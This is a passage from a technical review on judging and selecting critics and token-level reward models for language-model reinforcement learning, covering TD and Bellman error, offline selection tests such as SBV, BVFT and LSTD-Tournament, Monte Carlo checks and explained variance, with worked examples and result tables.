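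The "sg" stands for stop-gradient, so training treats the quantity in brackets as a fixed target and adjusts only the other output. The lookahead term works like Monte Carlo training of a critic, but uses the model's own final score instead of an outside reward. The smoothness term uses the next output as its target, as standard TD learning does. Nikulkov proves that both terms have the same ideal solution, in which each output is the expected final score given the text so far.

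Nikulkov tested the models on a held-out tenth of a public preference dataset from Skywork. Besides accuracy at the last token and halfway through, he measured the mean squared step change, which is the squared TD error averaged over tokens, and the mean squared distance from each output to the final score. These are the results for models built on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Model | Last-token accuracy | Halfway accuracy | Squared step change | Squared distance to final score |
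|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 92.6% | 51.1% | 9.18 | 13.62 |
| DPO-based scorer | 84.4% | 79.8% | 0.02 | 56.72 |
| TC-λ, an earlier consistency method | 92.3% | 71.7% | 0.08 | 2.88 |
| TCRM | 92.5% | 84.7% | 0.06 | 1.22 |

A team that selected by step change would choose the DPO-based scorer, which has the lowest last-token accuracy and by far the largest distance to the final score. If the scorer's running total correctly predicted the final score, successive changes would be uncorrelated and their squares would add. Over responses of at most 1,024 tokens, a squared step change that rounds to 0.02 could then produce a squared distance of no more than about 26. The measured value is more than twice that, so many of the small steps must go in the same direction.

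In Nikulkov's experiments with one extra loss term each, a smaller step change also did not mean higher accuracy. With only the smoothness term, at a weight of 0.1, the squared step change was 0.05 and halfway accuracy was 61.1 percent. With only the lookahead term, at a weight of 0.01, the step change was 13 times as large but halfway accuracy was 77.9 percent. The smallest step change, 0.002, came from a model trained with a heavy lookahead term and no stop-gradient. Its last-token accuracy was 83.6 percent, compared with 92.6 percent without the term.

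Although step change was misleading for comparing models trained with different recipes, a smaller step change mostly went with better halfway accuracy among the models trained with only the smoothness term.

### Smaller scores have smaller errors

Dividing all of a reward model's scores by 10 divides its squared TD error by 100 but leaves every ranking, and therefore accuracy, unchanged. A reward model with a narrow range of scores will look consistent for that reason alone.

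This may have happened in another of Nikulkov's experiments, in which he trained TCRM on three datasets and tested each model on Skywork's held-out pairs:

| Trained on | Last-token accuracy | Halfway accuracy | Squared distance to final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 92.1% | 84.6% | 1.23 |
| UltraFeedback | 83.1% | 71.4% | 0.45 |
| Helpful-Harmless | 73.4% | 66.5% | 0.52 |

The most accurate model has the largest distance. Models often give less varied scores to unfamiliar data, which would explain the pattern, though Nikulkov doesn't report the spread of the scores.

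Dividing each candidate's squared errors by the variance of its final scores corrects for differences in scale. The variance among responses to the same prompt is the better divisor, because score differences between prompts don't affect training. PPO critics don't need this correction if they all predict the same reward model's scores, because a critic that shrank its predictions would make large errors at the last token. Critics trained for different reward models aren't directly comparable.

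### Three critics and one decisive token

TD error has a deeper flaw that rescaling can't fix. Suppose the final reward is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a single token halfway through the response settles which. The other tokens make no difference. Three critics all predict 0.5 up to that token:

- The true value function moves to 1 or 0 as soon as the token appears.
- The constant critic stays at 0.5 until the end.
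- The halfway critic moves to 0.75 or 0.25 and stays there until the end.

| Critic | Squared TD error at the decisive token | Squared TD error at the end | Total | Total squared Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value function | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Halfway | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

The true value function changes by 0.5 at the decisive token, which gives a squared TD error of 0.25. The constant critic has the same error at the end, when the reward arrives. The halfway critic splits the change into two steps of 0.25, whose squares sum to 0.125. TD error therefore ranks the halfway critic first and gives the same score to a perfect critic and one that has learned nothing about the response.

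Longer responses make this worse. If 100 steps remain, counting the decisive token and the final step, a critic's estimate can move toward the right answer by 0.005 per step. Its total squared TD error is then 100 × 0.005² = 0.0025, which is a hundredth of the true value function's.

Collecting more held-out responses won't help, because the true value function's 0.25 isn't sampling error. For any prefix, the average squared TD error splits into two parts:

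$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_t^2] = \epsilon(s_t)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big[\text{next prediction}\big]$$

(At the end of the response, the reward takes the place of the next prediction.) The squared Bellman error measures inconsistency, which the test is supposed to detect. The variance measures how much the critic's prediction depends on the next token, and a good critic's prediction should depend on it to some extent. At the decisive token, the Bellman error is zero for all three critics, but the variance is 0.25 for the true value function, 0.0625 for the halfway critic and 0 for the constant one. The metric therefore gives worse scores to critics whose predictions respond more to this token.

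Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the double-sampling problem. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, describe it as the main obstacle to the most natural way of choosing a value function, which is to pick the one that violates the Bellman equation least. The name comes from the remedy, which is to draw two next tokens independently from the same prefix and multiply their TD errors. The average product is the squared Bellman error, with no variance added. A stored response contains only one next token for each prefix, and squaring its TD error uses the same draw twice, which adds variance.

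The bias also arises in text generation because the policy chooses each token at random, even though appending a particular token to a prefix always gives the same result. TD error and Bellman error would be equal only if the policy always wrote the same response to a given prompt. The next section covers selectors that remove the bias.

The same flaw can affect training. Nikulkov shows that if the smoothness loss adjusted all the outputs together, the ideal output at each token would be

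$$r_t = \frac{r_{t-1} + \mathbb{E}[r_{t+1}]}{2}$$

In the example, this gives (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 after a good token, which is the halfway critic's output. Stop-gradient prevents this by holding the next output fixed while training adjusts the current one. A held-out metric has no equivalent safeguard because it only sums the squared differences.

A simple check can detect a critic whose predictions move too little. It measures the correlation, across prefixes, between the current prediction and the final score minus that prediction. For correct values, the correlation is zero. For the halfway critic it is positive, since a prediction of 0.75 is always 0.25 too low and a prediction of 0.25 is always 0.25 too high. Nikulkov found a positive correlation for TCRM and concludes that the model doesn't make full use of the text so far. The smoothness term may be part of the cause.

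### Errors that cancel and data that are missing

Even a perfect measurement of the Bellman error wouldn't solve the selection problem. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots whose movements involve no randomness, so the TD error and the Bellman error are identical. They found that the Bellman error was still a poor guide to value error.

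One reason is that errors cancel. Without discounting, the Bellman error is a difference between two value errors:

$$\epsilon(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta(s_{t+1})] - \Delta(s_t)$$

Bellman error mostly measures how much a critic's error changes from one token to the next. Suppose one critic is 0.3 too high at every point in a 1,000-token response. Its Bellman error is zero except at the last token, so its mean squared Bellman error is 0.00009. A second critic alternates between 0.3 too high and 0.3 too low. Its predictions are just as far from the truth, but its mean squared Bellman error is 0.36, about 4,000 times larger.

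The second reason is missing data. A low Bellman error guarantees accurate values only if the test data cover everything the policy might do from each prefix. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if any relevant step is missing, a critic can have zero Bellman error on the data and an arbitrarily large value error.

Preference datasets can easily create such gaps. Suppose a curated set of good answers always follows "It's" with "Canberra". A critic that predicts 0.90 both before and after "Canberra" has zero TD error there. The correct value after "It's" is 0.54, because this policy writes "Sydney" 40 percent of the time, but no response in the set shows this mistake. Cutting off long responses has a similar effect because it removes the final reward. A critic that always predicts 7 then has zero TD error on those responses.

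### How much value error a small Bellman error allows

There is a bound that connects the two errors. Applying the previous formula repeatedly from $s_t$ to the end of the response gives

$$\Delta(s_t) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \epsilon(s_k)\Big]$$

so the value error can be as large as all the remaining Bellman errors put together. Fujimoto and colleagues state this with a discount factor $\gamma$, where the average Bellman error is multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. For undiscounted text, the number of remaining tokens plays that role. An average Bellman error of 0.01 over 1,000 tokens allows a value error of 10 at the start of the response. If rewards run from 0 to 1, that is no guarantee at all.

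For a 1,000-token response, the average Bellman error would have to be below 0.0001 to guarantee a value error below 0.1. An error that small is very hard to detect in single TD errors, because even the true value function has much larger ones. If the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the true value function's squared TD errors add up to 0.25 on average over the response. The typical TD error at each token is then 0.016, which is noise about 160 times as large as the 0.0001 threshold.

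Adding up the TD errors without squaring them avoids both the bias and the cancellation. The intermediate predictions drop out of the sum, leaving $r - \hat V(s_t)$, the final reward minus the critic's prediction. Its average over many continuations is the value error with its sign reversed. This is a Monte Carlo check, which a later section covers, and it no longer tests consistency between tokens.

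### When the lowest Bellman error picks the worse critic

Fujimoto and colleagues compared methods of training critics on data from five simulated robots. For each robot, they collected one dataset from a fully trained policy and five from increasingly noisy versions of it. One method, Bellman residual minimization, reduces the Bellman error directly by adjusting both the earlier and the later prediction at each step. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, adjusts only the earlier prediction and holds the later one fixed, as stop-gradient does.

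These are the results for the humanoid, with value error as a share of the average true value:

| Data | Method | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the policy itself | Residual minimization | 1.11 | 6% |
| From the policy itself | Fitted Q-evaluation | 45.58 | 2% |
| From the least noisy version | Residual minimization | 0.53 | 69% |
| From the least noisy version | Fitted Q-evaluation | 137.83 | 3% |

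With data from noisy policies, there were 25 comparisons between the two methods, one for each combination of robot and noise level. In all 25, residual minimization had lower Bellman error but higher value error, so selecting by Bellman error would have picked the method with the less accurate value estimates.

The metric was less harmful with data from the policy itself. Selecting by it gave the better critic for one robot and the worse one for two, and the value errors for the other two robots were too close to tell apart. Fujimoto and colleagues also tested Monte Carlo critics, which are trained directly on the observed returns. These usually had the highest Bellman error of the three methods, but residual minimization typically had the highest value error.

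The Bellman error correlated strongly with value error when the comparison included only critics trained by the same method, on data from the policy itself. This is probably because critics from one method tend to be wrong in similar ways. The result matches the pattern in Nikulkov's experiments with the smoothness term, and it suggests that a team could use the Bellman error to compare checkpoints or settings of one recipe. For stochastic text, the team would also have to handle the double-sampling problem, which these experiments avoided by design.

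### Whose continuations the test assumes

A TD test is valid only if the next tokens come from the policy being evaluated. As Lambert notes, a value function's targets change as the policy changes, so a critic that was accurate at the start of a run can be wrong later even if the critic itself has not changed.

In the Australia example, the improved policy writes "Canberra" 95 percent of the time, which raises the correct value after "It's" from 0.54 to 0.855. On responses from the old policy, a critic that predicts 0.855 has a Bellman error of −0.315, while an outdated critic that still predicts 0.54 has an error of zero, so the test would favor the outdated critic.

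This is easier to correct for TD error than for measures that use whole responses, because the team can weight each TD error by the density ratio of the next token alone. That ratio is 0.95/0.60 for "Canberra" and 0.05/0.40 for "Sydney". Ratios for single tokens are usually moderate, unlike those for whole responses. However, the weights correct only the choice of next token. The prefixes still come from the old policy, so the test provides little evidence about the kinds of text that only the new policy produces.

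For a PPO critic, it is simpler to use fresh responses, because PPO generates them anyway and the team can set some aside before the critic trains on them. For a scorer trained on a preference dataset, the relevant continuations depend on the scorer's purpose. TCRM predicts the outcome if a response continues like those in its training data, and Nikulkov acknowledges that this prediction becomes less accurate as PPO changes the policy. In his runs, PPO with a frozen TCRM as its critic still matched the validation scores of ordinary PPO.

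### Does low TD error lead to better outputs?

No published study appears to have ranked several preference-trained critics by TD error on held-out responses, used each one in training, and compared the ranking with output quality. The case for selecting language model critics by TD error therefore rests on indirect evidence.

The closest evidence comes from Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*. They trained a reward model to score each step of a mathematical solution using TD targets, and compared it with a standard step-level model. Both learned from whether answers were correct, not from preferences. The TD-trained model had an average TD error of 0.174, against 0.281 for the standard one. It also did better in three of four best-of-N comparisons on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

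| Solutions from | N | Standard model | TD-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 128 | 53.4% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,024 | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 128 | 44.4% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,024 | 44.8% | 45.6% |

The largest of these gains is 11 problems out of 500. The comparison includes only two reward models, so it can't separate the effect of low TD error from the effects of other differences in training. For example, the TD-trained model's targets also depended on the length of each step. Part of the drop in TD error may come from a narrower range of scores, since Zhang and colleagues report that their method raises low scores and lowers high ones.

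Nikulkov ran PPO twice with preference-trained models and compared the final outputs. One run used an ordinary reward model and a critic that started as a copy of it. The other used TCRM as the reward model and a lightly adapted copy of it as the critic. The two reward models' squared step changes differed by a factor of about 150, but Gemini 3 Pro judged the policies about equally good, preferring the TCRM policy's response on 33.7 percent of 1,000 prompts and the other policy's on 34.3 percent.

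This was a lenient test of the critics. The ordinary critic became accurate within 20 to 30 training steps, so the two critics probably differed much less for the rest of the run. Nikulkov also set PPO to use the critic only as a baseline, which limits the harm from a bad critic.

Research outside language models is less encouraging. Fujimoto and colleagues cite three earlier papers that used TD error to choose among policies trained on stored data, and all three found that it only weakly predicted how well the policies performed.

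For now, TD error is more useful for finding faults in one critic than for choosing between several. A team can list the tokens with the largest jumps in predicted value across a few dozen responses and read them. Jumps at a wrong number or a false claim are a good sign, while jumps at commas and line breaks suggest noise. A critic whose predictions barely change is the most suspect, even though its TD error may be very low.

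## Corrected Bellman-error tests for choosing among value functions

Squared TD error is lower for the halfway critic than for the true value function because it includes the ordinary variation between possible next tokens. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where policies learn from logged data without being run, have developed several tests that remove this variation. These tests usually compare Q-functions, which predict the final reward from a state and an action. In text, a prefix plus its next token is a longer prefix, so the tests can be rewritten for critics, as in the formulas below.

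### Earlier attempts with plain TD error

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) trained 256 policies on each of ten simulated control tasks and tried to find the best ones from logged data alone. Average TD error "clearly underperformed" their main statistics, such as the predicted value at the start of an episode. In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) cite a similar failure reported in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which deals with healthcare.

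In *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019), Irpan, Rao and colleagues study the setting closest to text, robot tasks with no discounting and a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end. They compare a candidate's average prediction on successful episodes with its average on all episodes, without using the Bellman equation. This comparison outperformed their baselines, which included TD error.

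If half of the tokens come after the decisive one, the true critic scores 0.25 on this measure, the halfway critic 0.125 and the constant critic 0. But a critic that overshoots, jumping to 1.5 or −0.5, scores 0.5, higher than the true one. Irpan and colleagues also have a version that uses only whether each prediction exceeds a threshold. Overshooting doesn't raise the score in that version, but the true and halfway critics tie.

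### Supervised Bellman Validation

Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, estimate the Bellman error by regression. For each prefix $s_t$, the target $y_t$ is the critic's prediction one token later, or the final reward if the response ends. Supervised Bellman Validation (SBV) then has three steps:

1. Split the logged responses, typically 80 percent for training and 20 percent for validation.
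2. For each candidate critic $\hat V$, train a separate model $g$ on the training part to predict $y_t$ from $s_t$.
3. On the validation part, compute the average of $(\hat V(s_t) - g(s_t))^2$ and choose the candidate with the lowest result.

A regression with squared loss learns the average target for each prefix, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, $g$ is the average next prediction. The critic's distance from $g$ is then the Bellman error without the added variance. The three critics would get totals of 0 (true), 0.0625 (halfway) and 0.25 (constant), so SBV would choose the true one.

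This depends on the regression detecting the decisive token. A regression that misses the token predicts 0.5 everywhere, so the constant critic matches its predictions exactly, while the true critic differs from them by 0.5 on every prefix after the token. A weak regression can therefore reverse the ranking. This risk is serious in text, where the decisive token might be one wrong digit in a long calculation.

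Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues reduce this risk by training the regression on the TD error itself, a method they call Identifiable Bellman Error Selection (IBES). The true critic's TD errors average zero after every prefix, so even a weak regression can fit them. If the regression misses the decisive token, the three critics get the same score. On two simple control tasks and noisy versions of them, IBES needed less data than SBV to choose well.

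Zitovsky and colleagues tested SBV on four Atari games, with three datasets per game and 100 candidate Q-functions per dataset. The table shows the average quality of each method's top five policies, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible five and 100 the best:

| Method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBV | 95 | 81 | 69 | 65 |
| Squared TD error | 87 | 64 | 60 | 47 |
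| Importance sampling | 66 | 37 | 43 | 24 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 98 | 41 | 53 | 34 |

Fitted Q-evaluation ran on only one dataset per game because it needs so much computation. Supervised Bellman Validation (SBV) was also slow, taking almost a week per dataset on six A100 GPUs. Squared temporal-difference (TD) error came second in three of the four games and used a small fraction of the computation SBV needed.

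SBV also needs at least one accurate candidate. In a toy problem with 30 candidates, Zitovsky and colleagues looked separately at those with high Bellman errors. The candidate with the lowest error in that group earned a return of 0.185, although another earned 0.953. When the set included accurate candidates, the candidates with the lowest errors were nearly optimal.

### Batch Value-Function Tournament

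Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, avoid training a regression model by using the candidates' own predictions to group similar prefixes. Their Batch Value-Function Tournament (BVFT) works as follows:

1. Round every candidate's predictions, for example to the nearest 0.1.
2. For each pair of candidates, $i$ and $j$, put two prefixes in the same group if $i$ gives both the same rounded prediction and so does $j$.
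3. Within each group, average candidate $i$'s targets $y_t$.
4. Measure how far $i$'s predictions are from these group averages.
5. Give $i$ its worst result over all opponents $j$, and choose the candidate whose worst result is lowest.

Suppose we compare the true critic with the constant one. All prefixes that follow a good decisive token form one group. In this group, the true critic always predicts 1, and its targets are all 1. The constant critic predicts 0.5, but its average target is above 0.5 because some of the prefixes come just before a reward of 1.

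Comparisons between two wrong critics can give meaningless results, but they don't harm the selection, because the true critic scores zero in every comparison, apart from rounding and sampling error, and every wrong critic is compared with the true one at least once.

The number of groups depends on the rounding, not on how many texts are possible. With predictions between 0 and 1 rounded to the nearest 0.1, a pair of critics can form at most 121 groups. This is convenient for long text, but the rounding is hard to choose because rounding too finely adds variance and rounding too coarsely adds error. If every prefix has its own group, BVFT becomes squared TD error again, as Zhang and Jiang (2021) show in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They try several levels of rounding and keep the one that gives the lowest loss.

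In tests on five Atari games and four simple control tasks, with 10 or 15 candidates at a time, BVFT almost always beat squared TD error by a wide margin. On Atari, it did about as well with 50,000 logged steps as fitted Q-evaluation did with a million. On three simulated robots, however, no method that relied on the candidates' original critics consistently beat random choice, because those critics were poor.

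Later results for BVFT are less favorable. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues found that it performed much like squared TD error. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found the same on another task. They suspect that 3,200 logged steps were too few to form useful groups.

### LSTD-Tournament

Liu, Zhao and colleagues propose a simpler test, which needs neither groups nor a trained regression. It multiplies a candidate's TD error at each step by the prediction of some candidate $k$ for the same prefix, averages the products, and takes the largest absolute result over all $k$:

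$$\mathcal{L}(\hat V_i) = \max_k \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_k(s_t)\,\delta_{i,t}\big]\Big|$$

Here $\delta_{i,t}$ is candidate $i$'s TD error, and $k$ can be $i$ itself. The method chooses the candidate with the smallest $\mathcal{L}$. The name comes from least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD), an older method for fitting value functions.

The true critic's TD errors average zero after any prefix, so they still average zero when multiplied by any number that depends only on the prefix. Because the errors aren't squared, the variation between next tokens cancels in the average. A wrong critic's TD errors are partly predictable from the text, and multiplying them by a better critic's predictions gives a nonzero average.

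For the constant critic, the only nonzero TD error comes at the end. It is +0.5 after a good decisive token, where the true critic predicts 1, and −0.5 after a bad one, where the true critic predicts 0. The average product is ½(1 × 0.5) + ½(0 × −0.5) = 0.25. This table gives all nine results, summed over each response:

| Critic being tested | Times true critic | Times constant critic | Times halfway critic | Largest |
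|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Halfway | 0.125 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

Unlike squared TD error, the test picks the true critic. It doesn't need much data in this example. Each response contributes +0.25 or −0.25 to the true critic's average, so with 100 responses the standard error is 0.025, a fifth of the halfway critic's score.

The test also detects a constant offset, which barely affects the Bellman error in long responses. A critic that is always 0.3 above the true value would score 0.24, worse than the halfway critic.

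The column for the constant critic is all zeros because multiplying by a constant only checks whether predictions are right on average. If every candidate missed the decisive token, a critic that always predicted 0.5 would get a perfect score. The best critic in the set therefore limits how informative a low score can be.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They made 15 versions of the simulator with different gravity, and another 15 with different amounts of random noise. In each test, they treated one version as the real world and took 3,200 logged steps from it. The candidate value functions came from all 15 versions. They measured how accurately the chosen candidate predicted a policy's performance.

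LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable method. Other methods sometimes beat it but failed badly when the researchers changed which simulator served as the real environment. When the logged data came from a very different policy, no method did well throughout, and LSTD-Tournament did worse than random choice in one case. The tests also favored LSTD-Tournament because the candidates always included the exact true value function.

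### Coverage and the invertible matrix

All three methods assume that some candidate is close to the truth and that the data cover what the policy does. BVFT has the strictest coverage condition, which caps the ratio between the probability that any step leads to a state and that state's probability in the logged data. In text, appending a token has only one possible result, so every possible prefix would need a minimum probability in the data. This is as unrealistic as the global coverage described earlier. The basic guarantee for SBV has a similar requirement. Both methods could still work on text, but their guarantees would be vacuous.

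LSTD-Tournament replaces this with a condition on a small matrix for each pair of candidates. Write $\phi(s) = (\hat V_i(s), \hat V_j(s))$ for their two predictions. The matrix is

$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s_t)\,(\phi(s_t) - \gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1}))^{\top}\big]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If one of the pair is the true value function and $A$ is invertible, only the true one satisfies the equations that the test checks. If $A$ is not invertible, a wrong candidate may satisfy them too.

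With $\gamma = 0.99$, a critic that always predicts 0.5 leaves a difference of 0.005 at every step, so every step provides evidence about its level. Without discounting, the difference is zero until the response ends, so only the last token provides evidence. The undiscounted test therefore needs complete responses, with the value after the end set to 0. If the team cuts every response off before its reward, any pair that includes a constant critic has a matrix with a column of zeros, which is not invertible.

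For complete, undiscounted responses, the matrix is invertible unless one candidate is an exact multiple of the other or always predicts zero. But it may be only barely invertible, and the guarantee weakens as the matrix's smallest singular value shrinks. Averaging over tokens divides that value by the length of the response. For the true and halfway critics on 1,000-token responses, it is about 0.00002. Extended to this case, with rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee would require about $10^{15}$ tokens to ensure an error below 0.1. The example above needed only about 100 responses, so the guarantee is of little use for estimating how much data a team would need in practice.

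The scale of the candidates' predictions also matters, because a candidate with very large predictions would dominate the maximum. In their main experiments, Liu, Zhao and colleagues also used differences between candidates' predictions as multipliers, and divided each multiplier by its standard deviation. A team that does this has to remove exact duplicates and constant critics first, since both lead to division by zero.

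### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation, one of the training methods that Fujimoto and colleagues compared, can also rank policies. It trains a new value function for each policy on the logged data and ranks the policies by their predicted value in the starting states, so none of the original critics has to be accurate.

Paine and colleagues had good results with fitted Q-evaluation. The critics from the original training overestimated the policies' values on every task, and on the humanoid tasks they made the worst policies look like the best. Retraining the critics this way greatly reduced the overestimates. Policies that stayed close to the behavior in the logged data were easier to rank.

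The method's results can depend heavily on its own settings, though. In a bicycle-balancing task, Zitovsky and colleagues ran it with two versions of the same training algorithm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the top three policies averaged 0.24 with one version and 0.88 with the other. In a mobile-health task, two settings gave 0 and 0.98. In three of these four runs, the method's top choice was a candidate trained with the same algorithm and settings as the evaluator, so the method may favor candidates that resemble its evaluator.

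Miyaguchi (2022), in *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee*, proposes ways to choose the settings for fitted Q-evaluation. Zhang and Jiang used a version of BVFT for the same purpose. On three simulated robots, their version gave more accurate estimates than the best single choice of settings, probably because it could choose different settings for each policy.

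Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of failure. They trained 90 policies on logged Atari data and evaluated each with fitted Q-evaluation on five datasets. The estimates did not rank the policies usefully, even though the data came from a standard benchmark and were not designed to be difficult. In a second experiment, on Breakout and Seaquest, neither fitted Q-evaluation nor IBES consistently beat choosing at random.

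The two methods tended to fail for different reasons. Fitted Q-evaluation sometimes greatly overestimated one policy, while IBES sometimes chose a candidate that had a low Bellman error but was far from optimal. On the simple control tasks, using fitted Q-evaluation to shortlist ten candidates and IBES to choose among them worked consistently well.

### When logged data are enough

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, finding the best policy is no easier than measuring how good each one is. If a selector can always tell which of two policies is better, it can also be used to measure a policy whose value is between 0 and 1. The selector first compares the policy with a guaranteed reward of 0.5. If it picks the policy, the guaranteed reward is raised to 0.75, and otherwise it is lowered to 0.25. Seven such comparisons determine the value to within 0.01. A selector that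 needs little data would therefore give an evaluator that also needs little data.

No evaluator can reliably select among value functions from a realistic amount of logged data without further assumptions, such as good data coverage or a candidate set that includes a nearly correct value function. Without such assumptions, the number of logged episodes needed can grow as $A^{H-1}$, where $A$ is the number of possible actions and $H$ is the number of steps. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100-token responses, that is about $10^{465}$ episodes.

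Selection can be easier when the candidate model classes are nested, so that each contains the previous one. For this case, Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a method that finds a suitable class about as efficiently as if they had known it in advance, provided that the data have good coverage and that some class can represent every Bellman target computed from its own functions. The method could help a team decide how large a critic to train, but not choose among unrelated critics.

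### Using the tests on text

These experiments all come from control tasks, healthcare and games, so they provide no direct evidence about critics for language models. Most of the studies were also meant to find the best policy, and a badly scaled value function can still give a perfect policy if it ranks the actions correctly. A PPO critic has to predict the rewards of one particular policy, so its scale matters. LSTD-Tournament fits this purpose best because it was designed to evaluate a given policy.

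It also requires the least computation. A team with eight critics and 1,000 complete responses from the current policy would run each critic once over each response, as it would for TD error, and then compute only 64 averages. SBV would require training eight more models, each able to represent any distinction the critics make. Responses from an older policy would need the token-by-token reweighting described in the previous section.

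Much of the difficulty in this literature comes from being unable to run the policy. A robotics team may not be able to return a robot to an earlier state, but a language-model team can sample repeatedly from any stored prefix. Sampling a second next token removes the double-sampling bias without a regression or tournament. Sampling whole continuations lets the team measure the value error directly.

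Logged-data tests are more useful when fresh continuations are hard or impossible to get. The team may no longer have the weights of the policy that generated the responses, or the next step may depend on a real user's reply or a tool call that can't be repeated.

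## Checking critics against sampled continuations

A team that still has the policy can measure a critic's value error directly by sampling many endings for a partial response, averaging their rewards, and comparing that average with the critic's prediction.

### Cutting and resampling responses

The test has four steps:

1. Take held-out responses from the current policy and cut each one at several points.
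2. From each cut, sample K continuations from the same policy, with the same sampling settings as in training.
3. Score every finished response and average the K rewards. This average is the Monte Carlo value of the partial response.
4. Compare it with the critic's prediction at the cut.

If the reward is 0 or 1 and the true value is $V$, the Monte Carlo estimate from $K$ sampled continuations has a standard error of $\sqrt{V(1-V)/K}$. For $V = 0.5$, that is 0.125 with $K = 16$ and 0.031 with $K = 256$.

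The test takes a lot of compute because the policy has to generate all the continuations. Suppose a team has 200 responses of 1,000 tokens and cuts each at five evenly spaced points. If the team samples K continuations per cut, averaging 500 tokens each, every response needs 2,500 × K new tokens. The test then takes 8 million tokens with K = 16 and 128 million with K = 256, compared with 200,000 for the original responses. Testing more critics adds little compute, because the same continuations can be used for all of them.

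Choosing between critics takes fewer continuations than measuring a single value accurately. On average, sampling noise raises every critic's mean squared error by the same amount, $V(1-V)/K$, or 0.016 in the example with K = 16, so it doesn't favor any critic. For a fixed number of continuations, a team that ranks critics by squared error should therefore use many cuts with few continuations each.

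In principle K can be 1, with the original response as the only continuation. But all the cuts in a response then share one reward, which makes it hard to tell whether the critic's predictions change in the right places. A team that wants to know whether a single step helped or hurt needs a large K. Near a success rate of 0.5, the difference between two Monte Carlo values has a standard error of 0.18 with K = 16 and 0.044 with K = 256.

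### Explained variance

Explained variance is a standard summary of how well a critic fits:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y - \hat V)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

A perfect fit scores 1 and a constant prediction scores 0. The target $y$ can be either the final reward of each response, which PPO records anyway, or the Monte Carlo value of each partial response. The two targets can give very different scores for the same critic.

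Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, break the first version into three variances. $P_B$ is the variance of the true values across prefixes, $P_A$ is the variance of the critic's errors, and $R$ is the average variance of the final reward once the prefix is known. No critic can predict that last part, because it depends on tokens the policy hasn't written yet. The two versions are then

$$\text{against final rewards: } \frac{P_B - P_A}{P_B + R} \qquad\qquad \text{against true values: } 1 - \frac{P_A}{P_B}$$

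Suppose $P_B$ is 0.04, $P_A$ is 0.01 and $R$ is 0.21. The critic's explained variance is then 0.03/0.25, or 0.12, against final rewards and 0.03/0.04, or 0.75, against true values. The first score is low because even a perfect critic would reach only 0.04/0.25, or 0.16, against final rewards.

Scores from different prompt sets are not comparable, because the highest possible score differs between sets. On a set that mixes very easy and very hard prompts, $P_B$ might be 0.16 and $R$ 0.09. A critic with an error variance of 0.04 would score 0.48 there, four times the first critic's score, even though its errors have four times the variance. Scores from early and late training are not comparable either, because the policy's success rates change. A team should compare critics only on the same prefixes.

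A constant bias doesn't affect either version of explained variance. A critic whose predictions are all 0.3 too high scores the same as it would without that bias, so the team should also report the average error or the mean squared error.

Pan and colleagues prove that when a critic's explained variance against final rewards is positive, subtracting its prediction from the reward gives a less variable training signal than subtracting the batch's average reward, which requires no critic; when it is negative, the average gives the less variable signal. The theorem does not address the quality of the resulting policy.

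Explained variance is an imperfect guide even to how noisy the updates are, because gradient noise depends on the average squared signal, not its variance. In the first example, the average squared signal is 0.22 with the critic and 0.25 with the batch average. If the critic were also 0.3 too high everywhere, the average squared signal would rise to 0.31. The updates would then be noisier than with the batch average, even though explained variance would still be 0.12. Recentering the signal in each batch removes this problem.

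To test whether a bad critic harms training, Pan and colleagues trained a language model with PPO to play FrozenLake, a small maze game with slippery squares. They then continued training for 150 steps while adding random noise to every prediction of the trained critic. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, compared with a typical value of about 0.5 in this game. The success rate fell with each increase in noise, and training collapsed at 10.

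The experiment shows that critic errors can cause worse results, but it doesn't show that the threshold is at zero explained variance. With rewards of 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would already put explained variance at −3 or lower. Real critics also make systematic errors, which may do more or less damage than random ones.

Their method, Explained Variance Policy Optimization (EVPO), uses the critic only when explained variance is positive and otherwise uses the batch average. These are the best success rates each method reached in validation:

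| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 31% | 16% | 60% |
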